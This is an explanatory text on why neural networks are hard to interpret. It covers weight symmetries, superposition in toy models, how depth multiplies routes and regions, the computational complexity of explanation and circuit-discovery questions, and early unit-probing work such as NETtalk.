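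A penalty on large weights during training favours a particular scale for each unit. If A and B are the sums of squares of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights, multiplying the incoming weights by c and dividing the outgoing weights by c changes the total to c²A + B/c², which is smallest when the two terms are equal. Nothing similar fixes the order of the units, so comparing two trained networks unit by unit is meaningless until their units have been matched. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, cite work suggesting that separately trained networks may be close to each other after this matching.

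### Getting the weights back from the outputs

Although so many files are equivalent, the weights are not arbitrary in general. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, showed that someone who can only feed in inputs and read the outputs can often work out all the weights, up to reordering and rescaling.

Their method looks for creases between the flat pieces that make up a ReLU network's output. Each crease marks where some hidden unit switches on or off. In the counting network for XOR, the output depends only on s = x1 + x2. It is 0 while s is negative, rises with slope 1 until s = 1, and then falls with slope 1. The two creases show that there are two hidden units, one switching at x1 + x2 = 0 and the other at x1 + x2 = 1. The slope changes by +1 at s = 0 and by −2 at s = 1, which gives output weights of 1 and −2. The level stretch below zero shows that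 both units are off there. Together, these facts determine the whole network except for the order and scale of its hidden units.

In a network with more layers, the crease of a second-layer unit bends wherever it crosses the crease of a first-layer unit, because the first-layer unit starts or stops contributing there. The weight between the two units can be calculated from how sharply the crease bends. The theorem requires that the creases of every two connected units cross somewhere and that different patterns of active units give different flat pieces. It also excludes a negligible set of special cases, including the comparing network, whose two hidden units both switch at the line x1 = x2. In tests, Rolnick and Körding recovered the first layer of networks with up to four layers, including some trained on MNIST, to very high accuracy. They also recovered the second layer of two-layer networks,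 apart from a small fraction of weights in some cases.

*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) calls a setting of the parameters identifiable if the only other settings that compute the same function are its reorderings and rescalings. The paper proves that every architecture with at least two units in its input layer and in each hidden layer has an open set of identifiable settings, meaning that each one stays identifiable under any small enough change. The number of independent ways to vary the function is therefore the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units, which for the digit classifier is 13,002 − 32 = 12,970. Each hidden unit removes one dimension because its scale c is free, and the reorderings remove none because they are discrete changes, not continuous ones.

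"Most" in the title refers to architectures, so a particular trained network may still have other ways to change its weights without changing its output, which Grigsby and colleagues call hidden symmetries. For example, a unit might never switch on, or two units in neighbouring layers might never be on together, in which case slightly changing the weight between them has no effect. They estimated that in randomly initialised networks, the chance of having no hidden symmetries falls towards 0 with depth and rises towards 1 as the layers and the input get wider together. Trained networks may differ. Grillo and Montúfar also construct networks that have hidden symmetries even though no unit can be removed without changing the output.

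These theorems cover every possible input, but a digit classifier only needs to handle digits. The 1,040 weights on always-blank border pixels can't affect the output for any MNIST image, so the count falls from 12,970 to at most 11,930. The two XOR networks also agree on the inputs they need to handle, the four XOR inputs, but they differ at (0.5, 0.5), so no reordering or rescaling turns one into the other.

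Reordering and rescaling explain very little of a network's opacity, because anyone can remove their effects. If you rescale each hidden unit so that the squares of its incoming weights add up to 1, then sort the units in each layer by bias, all 4 × 10^26 reordered files and all their rescaled versions normally become one standard file. That file is no easier to read. Likewise, an outsider who recovered every weight by Rolnick and Körding's method would have only what the network's owner already had. These symmetries don't hide the computation, but they are a good reason not to attach meaning to "unit 7" or to a weight of 0.4 taken out of its network.

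### One unit for each thing, or a pattern over many

The way a layer encodes information better explains why a single hidden unit has no fixed meaning. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) contrast two kinds of code in *Distributed Representations*. A local representation gives each thing its own unit. In a distributed representation, each thing is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns.

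Their main argument for distributed codes is efficiency. Suppose 16 units have to record the position of a dot. A local code, with one unit per position, can distinguish 16 positions. If eight units record the column and eight the row, they can distinguish 64. A unit that is on half the time carries one bit of information, whereas one on 1% of the time carries about 0.08 bits, so giving rare things their own units wastes most of a layer's capacity.

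Hinton and colleagues also consider units that each respond to a wide, overlapping zone of possible features. With n units and zones of radius r in a k-dimensional space, the accuracy of the whole layer is proportional to n × r^(k−1). In six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the layer 32 times more accurate. But it also makes each unit less specific, so examining units one at a time doesn't show how precisely the layer as a whole represents a feature.

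This works only if few things are present at once. In the row-and-column code, dots at (2, 3) and (5, 7) switch on the same four units as dots at (2, 7) and (5, 3), so the layer can't distinguish the two cases. Hinton and colleagues call this the binding problem. Overlapping zones fail in a similar way when features are too close together.

A distributed code isn't always hard to read, however. Hinton's family-tree network represented each person as a pattern over six units, yet three of those units had obvious meanings. A code becomes hard to read when its units respond to sets of things that people have no name for.

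### Polysemantic units in a layer with room to spare

Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a unit that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. A unit could respond this way even if the layer has enough units to give each feature its own.

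Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, start from two features f1 and f2 with one unit each. Rotating this code by 45° gives

- h1 = (f1 − f2)/√2
- h2 = (f1 + f2)/√2

Both units now respond to both features, but no information is lost, because (h1 + h2)/√2 is exactly f1 and (h2 − h1)/√2 is exactly f2. The two feature directions are still at right angles but no longer line up with the units. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes polysemantic units in general to this kind of mismatch between the architecture's axes and the directions learned in training.

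In a ReLU layer, however, the rotated code can lose information. With f1 = 0 and f2 = 1, h1 is negative and ReLU sets it to zero, which leaves (0, 0.71). Setting both features to 0.5 gives the same result, so the layer's output no longer distinguishes the two inputs. This puts some pressure on training to line features up with units. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call this a privileged basis and stress that it is only an incentive. They report that when a small network had hidden biases and did not need ReLU's cut-off, training made all the biases positive, which kept the units' sums above zero, where ReLU leaves them unchanged.

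Chance can also produce polysemantic units. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and others on layers with at least one unit available for every feature. The random starting weights sometimes favoured the same unit for several features, and noise or a penalty that encouraged sparse activity kept those features in that unit. A polysemantic unit is therefore weak evidence that a layer has too few units for its features.

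### More features than dimensions

Superposition is the stronger claim that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A layer of 16 units can have at most 16 directions at right angles to one another, so if it represents 17 features, at least two must overlap. No rotation can then give each feature its own unit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on reading networks' internals, states a strong form of the hypothesis, in which a layer represents far more features than it has dimensions.

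Elhage and colleagues tested whether training ever produces such a code, using networks so small that they could see all of it. The input is a list of n made-up features. Each one is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m numbers and tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of W are the directions assigned to the features. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by how important each feature is.

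With two dimensions available, the network stored more of the five features as they became sparser. When the features were always present, it gave the two most important ones a dimension each and did not store the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. A version without the final ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions, however sparse the features were.

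The reason lies in the cost of overlap. When only feature i is present, at full strength, the error it causes in the reading of feature j is roughly

(importance of j) × ReLU(wⱼ·wᵢ + bⱼ)²

If the two directions point away from each other, wⱼ·wᵢ is negative and ReLU removes the error. A slightly negative bias also removes small positive overlaps. Without ReLU, every overlap adds error, and storing an extra feature never gives a net benefit. ReLU confines most of the error to inputs where several features are present together, which are rare if the features are sparse.

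### The pentagon by hand

A simplified pentagon shows what such a code gets right and wrong. Give the features A, B, C, D and E directions of length 1, spaced 72° apart in that order around a circle. Neighbours such as A and B have a dot product of cos 72° = 0.31, and features two steps apart, such as A and C, have cos 144° = −0.81. The reading for each feature is

ReLU(w·h − 0.31)

where h is the sum of the directions of the active features. The bias of −0.31 is just enough to cancel the overlap between neighbours.

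| Active features | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B at strength 0.62 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single active feature is read clearly, though at 0.69 instead of 1, and any feature weaker than 0.31 is read as zero. When A and C are both active, the only reading above zero is for B, which is absent. The directions of A and C add up to 0.62 times the direction of B, so the layer's two numbers are the same as when B alone is active at 0.62, and no decoder could tell the two cases apart. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with red, green and blue at 120° in a plane, where a dark red and a salmon pink land on the same point.

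The code can still be worthwhile. Suppose each feature is active 10% of the time, independently and at full strength. No features are active on 59% of inputs, and exactly one is active on another 33%. The only active features are two that aren't neighbours on just 3.6%. Overall, the pentagon gives the right set of active features on about 96% of inputs. Giving two features a dimension each and ignoring the other three would give the right set on only 73%.

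The layer's two numbers would be hard to interpret separately, because each would respond to nearly all of the five features instead of corresponding to one.

This toy network has no ReLU on its two hidden numbers, so it has no privileged basis. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the hidden layer and trained networks with ten features and five hidden units, keeping the best of 1,000 runs at each sparsity. When features were present at least half the time, the five most important features each got their own unit. As features became rarer, units began to represent more than one feature. When features were present 4% of the time or less, each feature corresponded to a pair of units. Five units make exactly ten pairs, so each unit helps represent four features. Activity in one unit narrows the possibilities to those four, and a second unit is needed to identify the feature. The task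 and the number of units stayed the same, so whether a unit had one meaning or four depended only on how rare the features were.

This evidence is limited because Elhage and colleagues invented the features and so knew exactly what to look for. They say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks, and they think the neat polygons may be partly peculiar to their set-up. They also define a feature in a real network as a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a unit, which is a little circular. Still, the toy models show that ordinary training can find such codes without being designed to. They also fit an observation about InceptionV1, whose later layers have more polysemantic units. Later layers respond to more specific, and therefore rarer, things, such as floppy ears instead of edges.

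### How wide the layer must be depends on how one reads it

An example with two features in a single dimension shows why the decoder matters. Shi and colleagues store f1 and f2, each either 0 or 1, as h = f1 − f2. Reading them as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) gives the right answer unless both are on. When the features are rare, both are almost never on, so these readings account for nearly all of the variation in each feature. The best linear reading, which has no cut-off at zero, accounts for only half of it, however rare the features are. Anyone who tried only linear readings would therefore conclude that much of the information was missing.

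The survey compares guarantees for larger layers. Suppose there are d possible features, of which at most k are active at once.

| Way of reading | Approximate width needed |
|---|---|
| One fixed linear map for every combination | k² × log d |
| Searching for the sparsest explanation of each activation pattern | k × log(d/k) |

Doubling the number of simultaneously active features roughly quadruples the width needed for the linear map, but only about doubles it for the search. In both cases the total number of possible features enters only through a logarithm, so a wide layer can store an enormous number of them. (The search also requires directions that are well arranged, and nobody can take that for granted in a trained network.)

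Ivanitskiy and colleagues study when the decoder from the toy models, ReLU(WᵀWx + b), identifies exactly which on-or-off features are active. With m units, n features and suitable feature directions, it can handle up to about m/log n active features if they are chosen at random, but only about √m if it has to work for every possible selection. For 10,000 units and a million features, these limits are roughly 700 and 100, ignoring constant factors.

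Each unit in a network's next layer takes one weighted sum and applies one cut-off, without any search procedure. A researcher can use far more computation on the same activations, and might recover features that the next layer can't use. To do so, the researcher also needs to know the features' directions, which toy models provide and trained networks don't. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to learn those directions, with a list that contains more directions than there are units.

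### Storing features is easier than computing with them

A hidden layer has to produce new features from old ones as well as preserve information, and producing them takes more units. Shi and colleagues report a theorem by Adler and Shavit about networks that receive on-or-off features and must detect, for each pair on a chosen list, whether both features are on. If only a few features are active at once, the number of features a layer of m units can store grows exponentially with m, but the number of pairs a network of that width can compute grows only as m²/log m, for a fixed depth and limited precision.

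The bound comes from counting bits. A few layers of width m have a number of weights proportional to m², and at limited precision each weight holds a few bits. Together, the weights must hold the roughly p × log p bits needed to specify which list of p pairs to compute, and in which order. The bound applies to an architecture that must be able to handle every such list, and a network specialised for one convenient list may need fewer units.

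Even so, m² can be much larger than m, so units can share computation as well as storage. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 hidden units to output the absolute values of 100 features. The obvious method uses two units per feature, as in the comparing network, and would need 200. When the features were always present, each unit served one feature, and no unit served the less important features. As the features became rarer, more units served several features each, until all of them did.

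In one of these absolute-value networks, a typical shared unit has incoming weights of 2 and −½ for two features, and outgoing weights of ½ and 2 to the matching outputs. When x1 = 1, the unit takes the value 2 and correctly adds 1 to the first output, but it also adds 4 to the second output, which should be 0. Another unit then pushes the second output below zero, and the final ReLU sets it to 0. Someone who examined only this correcting unit would see it respond to x1 and suppress the output for x2, even though the two features are unrelated. Like the heartbeat channel in Haufe's example, it cancels an error that comes from elsewhere.

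Training doesn't always find such solutions, as a series of experiments in Shi and colleagues' survey shows. Braun and others trained 50 hidden units to apply ReLU to 100 separate features, and the network did better than one that handled 50 features perfectly and dropped the rest. Bhagat and others then found that the set-up had mixed a little of each feature into the targets for the others, and the advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained on the unmixed task with the usual squared error, the network handled only half the features. When they instead used the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors much more heavily, the network handled all 100, with five to seven units per feature and ten to twelve features per unit. The number of roles a unit had therefore depended on how training measured error, even with the same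 task and the same number of units.

### What this suggests about the digit classifier

The classifier can represent the ten digit labels with fewer than ten hidden units because only one digit is present at a time, which is as sparse as features can be. In principle, two units in the last hidden layer would be enough. The ten digits would be ten directions in a quarter circle, with each output unit matched to one direction. These directions would overlap heavily, and both hidden units would respond to nearly every digit. So it isn't surprising that Hanada's four-unit layers could distinguish most digits.

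Strokes are much less sparse than the features that shared units most heavily in the toy models, because an 8 contains several curves at once and many strokes appear in a large share of all digits. This is some reason to expect less superposition in the first hidden layer, though "stroke" is a human guess at what the units represent. If a first-layer unit responds to half a loop and an unrelated diagonal, the cause could be superposition, a rotated code or an accident of the starting weights.

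## Why each added layer makes a network harder to read

Suppose a first-layer unit in the digit classifier responds to half a loop and an unrelated diagonal. A weight of 0.7 from a pixel to that unit is fairly easy to interpret, because the reader knows what a pixel is. A weight of 0.7 from that unit to a second-layer unit means "more of whatever the first unit responds to", so the reader has to explain the first unit before interpreting the weight. Likewise, interpreting a weight into an output requires first explaining the second-layer unit it comes from.

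### Counting the routes

The number of routes from input pixels to outputs is a rough measure of how hard a network is to read. With a single hidden layer of 16 units, the count is 784 × 16 × 10 = 125,440. The digit classifier has a second hidden layer of 16 units, which raises the count to 784 × 16 × 16 × 10 = 2,007,040. The second layer adds only 272 parameters, about 2% of the total, but multiplies the routes by 16. A third layer of the same size would raise the count to over 32 million.

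Each weight also lies on more routes. With one hidden layer, the weight from a pixel to a hidden unit lies on ten routes, one for each output. With the digit classifier's two hidden layers, it lies on 160, and each of the 256 weights between those layers lies on 7,840.

These counts overstate the difficulty, though. If every unit passed on its sum unchanged, the two million routes would combine into a single weight per pixel for each output, and ten pictures of those weights would show everything, as they do for a network with no hidden layer. ReLU prevents this by closing different routes for different images.

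### For a single image, the network is linear

For any one image, we can write the effect of ReLU as a set of on/off switches, one for each hidden unit. Let D1 be a 16 by 16 matrix that is zero except on its diagonal, where it has a 1 for each first-layer unit that is on and a 0 for each one that is off. Let D2 do the same for the second layer. Then the ten output sums are

y = W3 D2 W2 D1 W1 x + c

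where c collects the biases:

c = W3 D2 W2 D1 b1 + W3 D2 b2 + b3

The product W3 D2 W2 D1 W1 has ten rows of 784 numbers, so it can be drawn as ten pictures, one for each digit. For this image, the pictures show exactly how each output depends on the pixels. If eight units are on in each hidden layer, a quarter of the routes are open, and the pictures sum the contributions of those 501,760 routes.

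The pictures are valid only until a hidden unit switches on or off. In the comparing network for XOR, the first hidden unit is on when x1 is larger and the second when x2 is larger. At (0.6, 0.5) the output is x1 − x2, so raising x1 raises it. At (0.5, 0.6) the output is x2 − x1, so a small increase in x1 lowers it. Each formula is exact while its hidden unit is on, but doesn't describe the network for all inputs.

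In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) call the full list of switches an activation pattern and the set of inputs that share a pattern an activation region. Every region is convex, meaning a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. So if two images of a 7 have the same pattern, the network is linear on every blend of them. The digit classifier's 32 hidden units allow 2^32 patterns, about 4.3 billion, but the 70,000 MNIST images can produce at most 70,000 of them.

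Depth complicates the rule for setting the switches. A first-layer switch depends on one fixed weighted sum of the pixels. A second-layer switch also depends on a weighted sum of the pixels, but the weights in that sum change with the first-layer switches. In a third layer, the weights change with the switches in both earlier layers.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, derive from this a limit on how often the network can change its behaviour along a straight line, such as a gradual blend from one image to another. Each of the 16 first-layer units can switch at most once along the line, so together they cut the line into at most 17 pieces. Within a piece, each second-layer unit's sum is linear and can cross zero at most once, so the second layer can cut each piece into up to 17 smaller ones, giving at most 17 × 17 = 289 pieces. The same 32 units in a single layer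 could make at most 33.

### Ten folds with 20 units

Some networks do get this multiplying effect from every layer. The standard example comes from Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, and uses two hidden units:

T(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − 1/2)

T rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2, then falls back to 0 as x goes from 1/2 to 1. If a second copy of T takes this output as its input, it rises and falls once over each half of x's range, because the first copy's output covers everything from 0 to 1 both times. The combined function has four straight pieces, and each further copy doubles the number.

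| Copies in sequence | Hidden units | Straight pieces on [0, 1] | Units needed in one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | at least 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | at least 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 32 | at least 31 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 | at least 1,023 |

The last column follows from the limit for a single layer, where each unit can add only one crease. (Telgarsky's version puts an extra ReLU after each copy, which makes no difference between 0 and 1.)

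*A simple geometric proof for the benefit of depth in ReLU networks* (2021) compares this to cutting patterns out of folded paper. A single cut through a sheet folded several times appears in many places when the sheet is opened, while a flat sheet needs a separate cut for each place.

The example also shows how depth makes a single unit harder to interpret. In the ten-copy network, the second unit of the last layer is on in 256 separate intervals of x, and its one bias of −1/2 sets the position of 512 creases. Describing the unit in terms of x means listing all those intervals. A shorter description is that the unit is on when the ninth copy's output is above 1/2, but this only helps a reader who already knows how that output depends on x.

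This network is not opaque, however, because "fold the interval in half ten times" describes it completely, and a reader would probably find that easier than a list of 1,023 units. Depth can therefore make a network easier to describe when the layers repeat a step that people recognise, but ordinary training doesn't require the layers to repeat anything.

Even to approximate some functions, a shallow network needs far more units than a deep one. Telgarsky considers points along an interval whose labels alternate between 0 and 1. Adding a few units to a shallow network corrects its output on only a few points, while adding a few to a deep network can correct a fixed fraction of them. Telgarsky (2016) proved a more general version in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*. For every whole number k, there is a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units that no ReLU network with at most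 k layers and 2^k units can match to within an average error of 1/64. At k = 20, the deep network has 24,012 units, and a 20-layer network would need more than a million to come that close.

These theorems concern functions constructed for the proofs. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that the theorems don't show that practical tasks have this structure, or that training would find the compact deep solution if those tasks did.

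In their 2026 paper on identifiable parameters, Grillo and Montúfar prove a result that covers many more functions. For most architectures, there is an open set of weight settings whose functions no shallower network with generic weights (those that aren't special, finely balanced settings) can compute, however wide it is. So in this sense width can't replace depth, even for functions less contrived than ten folds. But the result only concerns exact computation, and a shallower network might still come close. Hanin and Rolnick cite Ba and Caruana's observation that researchers can often train shallow networks to imitate deep ones.

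### Trained networks have far fewer pieces than they could

Hanin and Rolnick asked how many regions a network typically has, as opposed to the most it could have. For a network with N hidden units, n inputs and random weights, they proved that the average number of regions per unit volume is at most

(T × N)^n / n!

when N is at least n. Here T is a constant that depends on the size of the network's gradients and the spread of its biases. The number of layers doesn't appear in the formula. For the digit classifier, which has fewer hidden units than inputs, the bound is just 2^32, so the theorem is only informative on low-dimensional slices of the input space.

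They also trained fully connected networks on MNIST and counted the regions in planes through the origin and two random training images. The count started near N²/2, which is 1,800 for three layers of 20 units. It fell slightly early in training and then recovered, with no exponential growth at any stage.

They explain that a network only gets a huge number of pieces if its units switch on and off repeatedly. For this to happen, each unit's sum has to swing back and forth over a wide range, or over a narrow range with a carefully placed bias. Random weights are unlikely to produce this, and gradient descent seems to have trouble learning it.

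The folding network is sensitive to its weights. Halving its outgoing weights changes T to ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − 1/2), which peaks at 1/2 instead of 1. The second copy only starts to fold above 1/2, and its input never exceeds 1/2, so ten copies produce the same two pieces as one.

A harder task doesn't necessarily make a network use more pieces. Hanin and Rolnick found that the number of pieces was close to its starting value even when networks had to memorise random labels. Qi and colleagues counted the pieces exactly in small networks with few inputs, and found that training on more randomly labelled points could leave a network with markedly fewer of them. In the hardest cases, the networks often also failed to form useful boundaries between the classes.

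So the number of regions is a poor explanation of why trained deep networks are hard to read. A typical network with 60 units divides a plane into about 1,800 regions whether the units are in one layer or three, but the regions are harder to describe with three. With one layer, each unit's boundary is a straight line across the plane, so 60 lines describe all the regions. With three layers, the later boundaries bend where they cross earlier ones, so 60 lines are no longer enough.

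Training also moves the boundaries, even if their number stays about the same. *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (2026) cites work in which regions moved away from the data points late in training and gathered near the decision boundary. In its own experiments, a formula for random weights accurately predicted how many switches a line between two held-out data points would cross in the untrained network. The change in this number after training depended strongly on whether the two points belonged to the same class.

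### The cost of exact answers

A reader might give up on describing the whole network and ask it precise questions instead. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, worked out how hard such questions are for a computer. They considered models that take inputs of 0 or 1 and give a yes-or-no answer, and asked four questions about them:

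- **Minimum change required.** Can flipping at most k inputs change the answer?
- **Check a sufficient reason.** If certain inputs keep their present values, does the answer stay the same whatever the others do?
- **Minimum sufficient reason.** Is there a set of at most k inputs that settles the answer in this way?
- **Count completions.** With some inputs fixed, how many settings of the rest give a yes?

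The table compares decision trees, perceptrons (networks with no hidden layer) and MLPs.

| Question | Decision tree | Perceptron | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change required | PTIME | PTIME | NP-complete |
| Check a sufficient reason | PTIME | PTIME | coNP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | PTIME | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count completions | PTIME | #P-complete | #P-complete |

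A question is in PTIME if some algorithm can answer it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the model. For an NP-complete question, a proposed solution is quick to check, but finding one is as hard as for any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly, and nearly all experts expect no polynomial-time method exists. For a coNP-complete question, a counterexample is quick to check. Σ₂ᵖ is one level above NP and coNP and covers questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every possible reply?", while #P covers counting the solutions to NP problems.

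A perceptron's decisions are easy to analyze because each input contributes separately to a single sum. You can find the smallest change that turns a yes into a no by flipping the inputs one at a time, starting with the one that lowers the sum most, until the answer changes. This method can fail in a network with a hidden layer, because the effect of flipping one input can depend on the others. In the comparing network, flipping either input alone at (0, 0) changes the output from 0 to 1, but flipping both leaves it at 0.

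A short construction shows how hard the question becomes. Take a map of towns joined by roads, and ask whether guards in k towns could watch every road, where a guard watches all the roads that meet in the town. This is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-complete and which Barceló and colleagues use in their proof. Give a network one input per town, equal to 1 if the town has a guard, and one hidden unit per road:

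h = ReLU(1 − u − v)

where u and v are the inputs for the towns at its two ends. The unit is on only if the road has no guard. Let the network answer yes when every hidden unit is zero. With no guards anywhere the answer is no, and flipping at most k inputs can change it to yes exactly when k guards are enough. Anyone who could always answer the question about the network quickly could also solve the guard problem quickly.

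This network has only one hidden layer, so the big jump in difficulty comes with that first layer. Barceló and colleagues note that all their hardness results hold for a small, fixed number of layers, and the classes in the table don't distinguish shallow MLPs from deep ones.

Parameterised complexity gives a way to compare networks of different depths. It is the study of whether a problem stays manageable when one quantity, here the number of flips k, is small. It uses a series of classes, W(Maj)[1], W(Maj)[2] and so on, based on logical circuits of increasing depth. For MLPs whose weights don't have too many digits, the minimum-change question with 3t + 3 layers is at least as hard as everything in W(Maj)[t] and no harder than W(Maj)[3t + 7]. The question is therefore within W(Maj)[10] for networks of 6 layers (t = 1), and at least as hard as everything in W(Maj)[11] for networks of 36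 layers (t = 11). If each class is harder than the one before it, which is unproved, then the question is strictly harder for 36 layers than for 6.

The theorem gives limited support to the idea that depth makes networks harder to interpret. It doesn't distinguish networks with two layers from networks with three, and it concerns only one question. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that computing time is the right definition of interpretability.

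### The cost of finding circuits

Researchers who study a network's internals usually ask about hidden units instead of inputs. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyzes how computationally hard it is to find circuits, the parts of a network said to carry out a piece of its computation. The paper treats a circuit as a subset of the units in a multilayer perceptron. It studies a local version of each question about circuits, which covers one input or a given set of inputs, and a global version, which covers every possible input.

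| Question | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Can at most u units give the network's answer on their own? (sufficient circuit) | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can removing at most u units change the answer? (ablation) | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Can copying the activations of at most k units from another input produce that input's answer? (patching) | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ᵖ |
| Does the answer survive the removal of any k units from a given set? (robustness) | coNP-complete | coNP-hard, in Π₂ᵖ |

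Π₂ᵖ contains the complements of the problems in Σ₂ᵖ, just as coNP contains the complements of the problems in NP. Adolfi and colleagues show that sufficient circuits are also hard to approximate in several standard senses, so settling for a nearly smallest circuit doesn't help. The problem remains hard in the parameterised sense (W[1]-hard) even if the network's depth, its largest weight and the size of the circuit are all small.

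Some weaker questions are easy to answer. Polynomial time is enough to find units that exceed a threshold on every input in one set and on none in another, as people do when they search for a "loop detector". It is also quick to find a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which gives the right answer and contains at least one unit whose removal would break it. The full network gives the right answer and an empty one doesn't, so removing units one at a time must break the network at some step. The circuit just before that step is quasi-minimal, and a binary search can find such a step after testing only a few points in the sequence.

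Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of practical methods. A popular algorithm by Conmy and others removes components one at a time when removing them has little effect on the output. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to find the smallest circuits in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones, which may contain many superfluous units and may fail on untested inputs.

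In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time, The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof. Anthropic (2026) published a separate refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The NP-hardness results still hold, because they show how to translate one problem into another, and a faster algorithm for 3-SAT doesn't undo the translation. The conclusion that no polynomial-time method exists depends on P ≠ NP, which is still open. But the refutation removes a major reason to think that these questions need fully exponential time.

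Neither Barceló and colleagues nor Adolfi and colleagues state their theorems under the refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis, but its refutation indirectly affects the W[1] results. Those results rule out an efficient method only if some problems in W[1] stay hard when the chosen quantities are small. The hypothesis would have implied that such problems exist. There is now one less reason to believe they do, but it may still be true.

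### Whether trained networks are hard cases

These are all worst-case results. They show that, given the assumptions above, no fast method works on every network. But there is no particular reason to expect a network trained on handwriting to encode a puzzle about towns and guards.

The digit classifier is small enough for a desktop computer to find the smallest sufficient circuit for a given image by testing all 2^32 subsets of its 32 hidden units. A network with ten times as many hidden units would have about 2 × 10^96 subsets, far too many to test. The digit classifier's opacity doesn't come from computational hardness, because even after the search, someone who learned that nine particular units are enough to recognise a certain 7 would still have to work out what those units do.

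Ignoring unrealistic inputs can make questions about a classifier harder to answer, as Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) show in *Hard to Explain*. Their example is a decision tree that separates images of 0 from images of 1. Finding a set of pixels that guarantees the tree's answer, with no unnecessary pixels, takes polynomial time if the answer must hold however the other pixels are filled in. If it must hold only for realistic images, the computer also needs a model of which images are realistic. When that model is a neural network, the problem is NP-hard, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

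Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) provide better evidence about trained networks in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. They find circuits and prove that each circuit's outputs stay close to the full network's for every input in a small neighbourhood around chosen images. They join the full network and a candidate circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and set the units outside the circuit to zero. A verification program then tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a fixed tolerance. They remove a unit from the circuit only if the proof still succeeds without it.

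On MNIST, the usual approach of testing sampled inputs took 0.3 seconds per circuit and kept 12.6 units on average, but only 19.2% of the circuits stayed within the tolerance throughout the neighbourhood. The provable method took about ten minutes, roughly 2,000 times as long, and kept only about three more units (15.8), and every circuit passed. Useful guarantees are therefore possible for small trained networks. However, the guarantee does not cover images outside the neighbourhoods, and Hadad and colleagues accept that current verification tools are still limited for state-of-the-art models.

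Even a provably faithful circuit may be larger than it needs to be. Hadad and colleagues give an example that includes three parts with outputs x2, x1 and x1, combined by XOR. The two copies of x1 cancel, so the result is x2. Removing any one part makes the circuit unfaithful, so a search that removes one part at a time stops with all three, even though the part that outputs x2 would be enough by itself. The search avoids this problem if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, and Hadad and colleagues prove that certain combinations of their guarantees ensure this.

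Ordinary training can produce hard cases too. In a small, informal set of experiments in 2026, researchers trained MLPs to recognise 16 secret binary strings, then tried to recover the strings from the trained networks. Networks of different depths had the same number of parameters. When the negative examples were random strings, the best search method recovered all 16 secrets from ReLU networks with one hidden layer and 14.5 on average from those with two or three. When the negative examples included near misses, which differed from a secret in only a few places, the best method still recovered all 16 from networks with one hidden layer, but only about four from those with two layers and two from those with three.

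## Experiments that probe and remove hidden units

Anyone with access to the network can record what a hidden unit does on thousands of inputs, or switch the unit off and see what changes, even where no fast method can find the smallest circuit. Researchers borrowed both methods from neuroscience and have used them since the 1980s. They have a large advantage over neuroscientists because they can record every unit at once and undo any damage.

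### NETtalk

NETtalk, which learned to read English aloud, was one of the first networks studied this way. Sejnowski and Rosenberg describe it in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (1987). It received seven letters at a time and output the sound of the middle one. The standard version had 203 inputs, 80 hidden units and 26 outputs, with 18,629 parameters, so it wasn't much bigger than the digit classifier. After training, it got 95% of the sounds right in the 1,000 most common English words, compared with 82% for a version with no hidden units.

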